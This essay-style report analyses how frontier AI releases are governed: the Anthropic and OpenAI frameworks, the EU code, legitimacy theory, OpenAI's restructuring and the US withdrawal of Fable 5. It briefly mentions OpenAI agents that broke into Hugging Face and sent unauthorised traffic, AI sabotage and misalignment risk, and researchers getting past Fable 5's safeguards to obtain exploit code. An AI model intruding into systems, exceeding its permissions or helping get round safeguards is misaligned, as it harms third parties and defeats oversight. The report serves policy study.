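Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, specified safeguards ahead of time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the framework grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, having come to think that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

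Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work. The last covers AI that automates research, above all AI research.

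Hacking is not among the four, even though Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. A company can therefore base one of its most important release decisions on a danger for which its framework has no threshold.

The research threshold shows how hard it is to define these abilities. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other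 reasons.

Tests for such an ability are also getting less decisive. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

For a model past one of these thresholds, Anthropic thinks a developer should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) attempts to make one. Its argument about misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. This claim rests on experience with earlier models, Anthropic's experiments with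 deliberately bad training and its assessment of the models themselves.

A developer can adapt an argument like this to unforeseen evidence, and readers can challenge its claims one at a time. But it is harder to tell whether the argument has failed than whether a company has two-person approval for access to its model files, because people can disagree indefinitely about whether a risk is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge the arguments.

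OpenAI has been moving in the same direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

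### What the frameworks require, and what rivals can change

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added one for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
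| **Risks covered** | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment, on an exploratory basis |
| **What a crossed threshold requires** | At "high", sufficient safeguards before release. At "critical", safeguards during development too | The company's own planned protections, which vary by threshold. The stronger "arguments" are recommendations for the whole industry | A review of the safety case before outside release, and before large-scale internal use for AI research; tighter security for the model's files |
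| **If a competitor has released a similar model** | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, under three conditions | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasoning, and its board and oversight trust must approve | In 2025 the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |

The companies' rules about competitors can weaken all their other promises. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause itself is about safeguards. If OpenAI can confirm that a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. But because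 the safeguards determine whether OpenAI can release a model, lowering the requirements can allow the kind of release that Fortune described.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to these decisions, so a rival's release may influence OpenAI more easily this way.

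Anthropic's fuller defence is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

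Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning one past the research threshold, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else and cannot yet make a strong safety argument. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it does not yet match them. Neither promise covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation for which Anthropic rewrote the policy.

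This reasoning is sound for any one company, but every company can use it. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure risk against their competitors. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival limits this decline but doesn't prevent it, because the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their standards.

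Anthropic can be stricter than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current, so the pause had not changed the rule.

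### The options between secrecy and open weights

A framework specifies what safeguards a model needs, but not who should get access to the model. Developers have many options between keeping a model secret and publishing its weights, the trained numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run it.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, put the options for releasing a model on a single scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Her six levels are fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. As a model becomes more open, more outsiders can study it and build on it, while the developer loses control over misuse. The gradual level differs slightly from the others because it describes movement along the scale.

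The table adapts her scale to the options developers were using in 2026, which divide users more finely than her scale does. The last two columns are inferences from how each option works.

| Option | Who has the model | What the developer can observe | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees, and AI agents working for them | Potentially every action, but by an unusual group of users | It can stop the model, but not reverse damage outside the company |
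| Selected testers | A few invited experts | Detailed reports on faults, from few people | It can end access |
| Vetted organisations | Customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Real professional use, as far as contracts and privacy allow | It can end access, but users keep what they have already learned |
| Guarded public service | Anyone who accepts the terms | Use on a huge scale, including attempts to get round the safeguards | It can tighten filters, ban users or withdraw the model, at a cost to customers who rely on it |
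| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Mostly what users choose to publish | It can stop distributing the files, but cannot recall copies |

Internal use can cause harm outside the company, even though it looks like the safest option and is not a release in the usual sense. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's framework covers some internal deployments for this reason. At the "high" level for hacking, it requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use.

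A guarded public service gives a developer the most information about ordinary use, and it depends on several layers of protection. Anthropic described a typical design in October 2024. It planned to vary the safeguards depending on who was using the model, check requests and answers automatically in real time, monitor use more slowly and thoroughly afterwards, and set up a procedure for responding quickly when someone found a way past the defences.

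Under the same plan, Anthropic could relax some safeguards for a partner if it judged both the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work to be good enough. Vetted organisations can therefore get more access than the public, because the vetting replaces part of the filtering. This helps a security firm that needs to examine real attacks. But the developer decides who is trustworthy, and a small charity with an old computer network may find it harder to qualify than a bank.

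A developer can also use several options for one model at once. OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but offer its advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Choosing an option therefore partly means deciding who gets which functions.

The choice of release option also affects the tests. If OpenAI intends to publish a model's weights, its testers should try retraining the model, since anyone who downloads it could do that to remove its refusals. A company that moves a model along Solaiman's gradient, for example by publishing the weights of a model already on sale, may have to repeat its tests even though the model has not changed.

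### How complete are the frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

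Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers infer that companies could do much better without waiting for new science, especially in governance, where the median was 20% and the best existing practices would have scored 75%.

Analysis and evaluation of risk had the lowest ceiling, at 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm it is willing to accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk has this problem, because two people could agree on the chance of a disaster and still disagree about whether it was small enough.

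Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. They tested for familiar dangers such as weapons and hacking, but described no process for finding others. Their plans for preventing loss of control over AI were mainly lists of research topics. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many companies promised only that they "may consider" a step as serious as a pause.

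The study graded documents, so a company would score badly if its framework was short, even if its practices were good, and would score well with a good framework that it ignored. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark follows a 2025 proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and someone with a different view of risk management might weight the criteria differently. Aviation and nuclear power also had decades of accidents to learn from. None of this explains the gap between the median and 54%, because that gap compares AI companies with one another.

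Anthropic's leading score applies to the policy it had before the February 2026 rewrite. The new version requires regular risk reports and some outside review, which may raise its governance score, but it weakened the old promise to pause, so a new overall score could be higher or lower.

### How the EU drafted its code

Companies draft these rules largely in private. Anthropic publishes a list of changes, and a copy with the changes marked, by the day a new version takes effect. Outsiders can then comment on a policy the company has already adopted. After the February 2026 rewrite, for instance, readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean two things, and Anthropic clarified the phrase in April.

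The European Union worked in the opposite order when it drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened the process in September 2024 with almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaigners, industry groups and officials from member states. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They took comments on each and published the final code in July 2025, about two months late.

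The list of systemic risks changed during drafting. The November draft named six: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By March the compulsory list had shrunk to four, having lost discrimination and the separate entry for automated research. Harmful manipulation remained, but wider dangers to democracy and fundamental rights had become optional, which helps explain the complaints from members of the European Parliament that spring. The final code kept the four and also required companies to consider the wider categories when identifying risks.

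During this public process, developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups such as Corporate Europe Observatory complained that these gave developers privileged access. But critics could still compare the November and March drafts, see that discrimination had moved, and object before the code was final. People outside OpenAI had no such chance before the company removed persuasion from its tracked categories.

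California chose a course between the two. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish frameworks but lets them design their own, and it gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach suits a field in which companies have much of the expertise and governments still lack evidence. A year after the law passed, the paper still treats how much detail a framework should contain as an open question. If too little detail is required, a company could comply by publishing vague promises like those Stelling and colleagues found.

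Public drafting is slow. The EU took more than nine months to draft one code, while Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Some of that speed was useful, because Anthropic had to correct its research threshold twice. But a company that can fix a definition in a few weeks can also weaken one that quickly, and the public usually learns of either change only when the new version appears.

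## Who approves a release inside a company, and is that legitimation?

After a company drafts a release rule or a shortlist of ways to release a model, somebody has to approve it, and one signature may be enough. Legitimation is more than approval because it gives people who disagree with a decision a reason to accept it. In 1983, a British driver who thought seat belts were useless still had to wear one, but could recognise Parliament's right to make the rule.

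### What legitimation adds to a decision

Charles Jones, whose 1970 textbook coined the term "policy cycle", distinguished between approving a programme and accepting the procedure by which programmes are approved. In the United States, approving a programme usually means building a majority in Congress, often several times, because a bill must pass through committees, two chambers and the president's office. But a vote in Congress settles a dispute only because most Americans already accept that Congress has the right to settle it.

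A company has approval procedures too, and its staff and shareholders mostly accept them. People outside the company never agreed to those procedures, although they may suffer if a model helps a criminal or escapes its developer's control. A company can legitimate a release only if these people have some other reason to accept the result.

Scholars of the European Union have studied a similar problem, because EU institutions make binding rules at some distance from voters. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from the decision solving their problems. In a 2013 article, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including how open it is and whether officials listen to the people affected.

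A new bypass around a town could have all three kinds of legitimacy. It has input legitimacy if residents elected the council that approved it, throughput legitimacy if the council published the plans, heard objections and explained its choice, and output legitimacy if the road takes lorries out of the town centre.

Schmidt argued that people may accept less say in return for good results, or put up with poor results from a government they chose. In her view, a good process cannot make up for a lack of say or good results, but a secretive or corrupt one can undermine both. If she is right, this is a problem for AI companies, because they mostly offer outsiders process, such as committees, reports and reviews.

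A legislature provides several things that a chief executive's signature doesn't. The list below is inferred from how legislatures work and is not an established test, but company procedures can be compared against it.

- Representation: the people affected choose the people who decide, and can remove them.
- Publicity: anyone can read the proposal, the debate and the vote before the rule takes effect.
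- A chance to object: opponents can speak, propose changes and sometimes win.
- Binding force: courts enforce the rule until the legislature changes it, which takes another public vote.
- Reach: the rule binds other people as well as its authors. Members of Parliament had to wear seat belts, and so did everyone else.

Reach matters because anyone who can impose an obligation on themselves can also lift it. Thomas Hobbes made this point about sovereigns in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Modern legislatures face the same problem as companies, and reduce it by making repeal slow and public and by leaving enforcement to the courts.

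### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Anthropic organises its approvals around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under the policy in force since July 2026, its specialists draft each report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether training and release plans can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

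Most releases fall between Risk Reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis of it. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the relevant release decisions, but the policy does not require a board vote on each model.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to represent the public interest inside Anthropic. When the company announced it in 2023, the Trust had five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic designed the Trust so that they would have no financial interest in the company, and planned for them to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees therefore influence releases mostly through the directors they choose.

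The board and the Trust can block Anthropic's plans directly in one situation. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both bodies must approve the Risk Report. This safeguard is well placed because it covers the argument a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting. But Anthropic's own specialists draft the case, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer review it, so management has considerable influence over whether it depends on the comparison with competitors.

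The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Trust, but does not need its agreement. Under these rules, the board could amend the policy to remove the Trust's right to approve Risk Reports, though a board mostly chosen by the trustees would probably hesitate to do so.

Anthropic's employees have more opportunity to object than anyone outside the company. At least 200 of them see each Risk Report without redactions, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. This gives them a formal channel for invocation, the one of Lasswell's functions that the five-stage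 cycle leaves out.

### Who approves a release at OpenAI

OpenAI uses the same process to approve releases and changes to its Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. According to OpenAI, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

OpenAI's board can reverse release decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand information. The chief executive can change the rules for release, though the board can undo the change. At Anthropic, the board must approve such a change before it takes effect.

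The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers OpenAI's legal duties, has a different amendment procedure. Senior staff such as the general counsel and the chief information security officer can propose updates, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a change only after it takes effect.

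### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and set conditions before agreeing not to object.

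The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains several conditions that affect releases:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require new safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
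- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings. The first chair under the agreement was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority.

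Senior company staff must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A San Francisco court hears any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year.

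These conditions gave the committee more power than the Preparedness Framework describes, since the framework predates the restructuring and mentions only a power of review. In May 2026, OpenAI was still referring readers to that older description for how it approves releases. Its 1 September announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release uses only "we", without mentioning the committee or naming the person who made the decision.

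The memorandum also does not mention the Preparedness Framework. The committee's approval right might cover changes to it, because that right extends to safety processes and practices. But OpenAI does not have to notify the attorney general before changing a threshold in the framework, although it must do so before changing the committee's authority.

Critics of the restructuring disagreed about the value of the conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, welcomed the committee's power to halt releases. But in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Hedley pointed out that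 the nonprofit and the company had the same directors at the time, apart from Kolter. This weakened the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors, because they would mostly be judging themselves.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The lack of past conflict does not prove that the committee would give way in a future one, and the new agreement gave it firmer legal support. But Weissman's objection is reasonable, because the value of the committee's power depends on someone being willing to use it.

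### How the companies compare with a legislature

The comparison below applies the five features of a legislature to each company's published rules. The judgements are inferences from those rules.

| What a legislature supplies | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The public elects nobody. Trustees without a financial stake choose directors | The public elects nobody in the company, but two elected attorneys general negotiated conditions |
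| Publicity | Publishes Risk Reports and rule changes, but deliberates in private | Publishes test results and reasons for major releases, but deliberates in private |
| A chance to object | Staff can, and outside reviewers in some cases | Staff can, and outside experts if OpenAI asks them |
| Binding force | Weak: the board can change the policy | Weak for the framework, stronger for the committee's powers, which a court can enforce |
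| Reach | Anthropic only | OpenAI only |

OpenAI's commitments are more binding because the attorneys general, who represent voters, obtained promises that the company cannot withdraw by itself. But they were reviewing a charity's restructuring, and they approved a system for stopping releases, not any particular release or threshold. Anthropic did not start as a charity, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to bargain with it.

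State and European law now require large developers to have safety frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses other documents to address legal requirements that go beyond it. OpenAI also has a separate legal framework, and OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The companies can therefore take back most of the promises that go beyond the law.

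### Anthropic's change of rule in February 2026

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy shows how easily a company can change a rule that might soon restrict it. The earlier policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged, with some hesitation, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

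Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version's research threshold describes a much more powerful system. Anthropic also dropped its unconditional promise to pause, which GovAI traces to the policy's first version.

The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to avoid its own rule, because a rewrite on this scale probably took much longer than two weeks. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised to write sabotage risk reports for all its more capable frontier models. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, so it was already doing much of what the old threshold would have required. Losing the promise to pause mattered more, because a report cannot replace it.

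Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He wrote that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said explicitly that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People had nevertheless got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later drop.

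Karnofsky's defence answers the charge of bad faith, because Anthropic had published its escape clause. It also confirms Hobbes's point. If the company could always revise the promise to pause, anyone who relied on the promise was relying on Anthropic's judgement about when to keep it. Parliament could also have repealed the seat-belt law, but only in public, and the drivers bound by the law could not have repealed it themselves.

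### Can outsiders supply what the companies lack?

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to give outsiders a larger part in checking their models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November 2026, and he wanted the law to require them across the industry. Similar assessments were starting at OpenAI.

An embedded evaluator may see much more than an outside tester who receives a finished model, and might notice, for example, that managers had classed a serious incident as minor. But in *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had described who outside it could stop anything. They argue that even an evaluator with the right to publish is closer to an auditor than to a supervisor.

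Anthropic had pointed to bank supervision as a model for its evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages that the company's plan leaves out. The bank does not control their pay. They can escalate a concern step by step, from a question to a warning to an order. At the top of that ladder they can act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. The paper proposes similar arrangements for AI:

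- Companies would pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own examiners directly.
- Evaluators would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.
- A supervisor who does not report to the chief executive could stop a short list of actions, including the release of a model above a stated level of capability.

*Who Can Say No?* also proposes a written record of each important decision, covering who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision and what happened next. The supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. If a manager overrode a warning, the record would name them. Reviewers would judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time, since punishing every bad outcome would encourage people to make the decision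 that is easiest to defend.

Under their third measure, companies would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and would commit in advance to finishing certain checks before the next step. At OpenAI, engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. An evaluator with the power to halt work would have been little help during those two months unless someone had recognised the problem.

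Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to say who can stop a model. They would accept an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has tested it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a named chair, and its power is clear on paper, but by this standard OpenAI would also need to show that the committee had used or rehearsed that power, or admit that it had not.

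The evidence for these proposals is mostly analogy. The authors collected fifty older mechanisms, including referees, quarantine and car recalls, and they acknowledge that these are "principles, not proof". Some of their examples also failed. The Swiss bank supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but the bank still collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. A company could also withdraw from a contract with a supervisor just when stopping would be most expensive, so they think the arrangement would eventually need a law.

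Even if the proposals worked, they would improve control over releases more than public consent to them. A well-paid, independent supervisor could stop a reckless release without a mandate from the public. In Schmidt's terms, the supervisor would add throughput legitimacy. The paper also draws on research on organisations to describe the risk that a company adopts a structure that makes it look legitimate while its everyday practice stays the same. An evaluator that couldn't object effectively could make a release look more widely approved than it was.

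#### Outside review

Separately, Anthropic has detailed rules for the external review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see almost everything, apart from material that Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They can publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

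External review gives outsiders a real chance to object, but it often comes late. A review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for one. The reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. They have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish these reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report. About once a year, it also commissions a check on whether it has followed its own procedures, but not on whether its decisions were good.

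OpenAI leaves more to its own discretion. It uses outside testers when it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available, and its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinions. OpenAI can therefore decide whether to hear from critics and what to do about their advice.

#### Public consultation

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models and invited public comment for six weeks. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their own scope without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues support the rule on shutdown, but point out that someone still has to control the shutdown mechanism and decide when to use it.

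A consultation like this lets people object before a rule is final, as the EU's consultation on its code of practice did. It is weaker than a vote because Microsoft can read every comment and then change nothing. The people who respond may also not be representative of the people the company's models affect. The draft code covers how models should behave, so commenting on it gives the public no say over whether Microsoft releases a particular model.

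### Does a product release need legitimation at all?

These comparisons with a legislature may seem unfair, since companies launch new ovens and accounting programs without seeking public consent, and nobody calls those launches illegitimate. Legislatures have already passed general laws on contracts, fraud and dangerous products. Within those limits a firm can sell what it likes, its customers consent by buying, and courts can make it pay if its carelessness hurts someone. On this view, legislatures legitimated AI releases in advance when they passed those laws.

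This argument is also a defence of voluntary safety frameworks. A company that writes one has promised more than the law requires. If critics then attack the company for lacking a public mandate, others may decide it is safer to promise nothing. Political approval also raises practical objections, since legislators would be slow, would know little about each model, and might favour companies that supported them or block models whose answers they disliked.

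Critics therefore have to explain why a frontier model is different from an oven. One difference is who bears the risk. An oven mainly endangers the household that bought it, but a model that can break into a hospital's computers endangers patients who have never used it, and a customer's consent does not cover them. Cars also endanger strangers, and legislatures responded with driving licences, speed limits and safety standards, which supports the critics' case.

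Another difference is the size of the possible harm. Courts normally award compensation after an injury, and victims can collect only what the company is able to pay. OpenAI's framework covers harms that could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A company has less reason than society to prevent harms that exceed its total worth, because it cannot lose more than that.

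Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws, but he rejects the claim that liability alone can ensure safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with him because the incentives "do not line up" (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Anthropic's policy would also ideally have outside bodies judge developers' safety arguments. So at least one leading developer does not treat its own approval as sufficient for the industry.

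Defenders of private approval could argue that an AI company might earn acceptance through years of safe releases, just as people accept a central bank's interest rates without having a say in them if things generally go well. But central banks usually get their powers and goals from a legislature. A good safety record is also less informative when the feared event is rare and enormous. Ten releases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a one in fifty chance of catastrophe each time, a risk few people would knowingly accept.

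The defenders' better reply is that none of these differences requires a vote on every model. Parliament does not vote on each new medicine. It passed a law, and a regulator applies that law to particular drugs. Similarly, a legislature could approve the rule for releasing AI models, and someone else could make each release decision under it. The company's approval chain would still be useful, because its staff know the model best, but the authority to accept risks on behalf of strangers would come from the law.

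General law is probably enough for a small chatbot update, but it is much less convincing for a model like Astra, which OpenAI placed above its threshold for critical risk. OpenAI's approval authorized its staff to release the model, and the company's published tests gave outsiders some reasons to trust the decision. But people who might suffer from an attack using Astra had no say in how much risk OpenAI could accept for them, so in their case the company had adopted a policy without fully legitimating it.

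## What approval do governments give, and on what authority?

Governments could supply the public authority that companies lack. We can compare what they have done so far by asking whether a legislature adopted each rule and whether anyone in government can stop a release.

| | Did a legislature adopt the rule? | Must a developer get approval before release? | Can the government stop or withdraw a model? |
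|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No. The president issued an executive order | Officially no | It forced two models off the market in June 2026, under a disputed reading of export law |
| California | Yes, in 2025 | No | Not under this law, but the attorney general can seek fines |
| European Union | Yes, in 2024 | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026, through the European Commission |

### The June 2026 executive order

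President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The date 5 June also appears because the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the order that day as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. It cannot give them powers that only Congress can grant. Trump based this one on his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws" and cited no particular statute as its basis. Its third section sets out an arrangement for new models:

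1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

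The 30 days are a maximum. In an earlier draft the figure was 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order places this window before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe it as the month before public release. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners have exclusive access.

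The arrangement covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was no better at hacking than its predecessors, would fall outside it. The order also has no pass mark and no procedure for refusing a release.

The third section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use this section to require a licence, but the order elsewhere leaves intact any authority they already have under other laws, so the disclaimer is narrower than a ban on licensing. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government for breaking its terms. A department that believed it already had the power to block a model could still use that power, and one department did so ten days later.

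### How the government withdrew Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger.

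The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

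If those tests are accurate, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little hacking ability from the world. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials could reasonably have worried that one gap in the safeguards meant there were more. But Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extremely strong, which makes the original withdrawal harder to justify.

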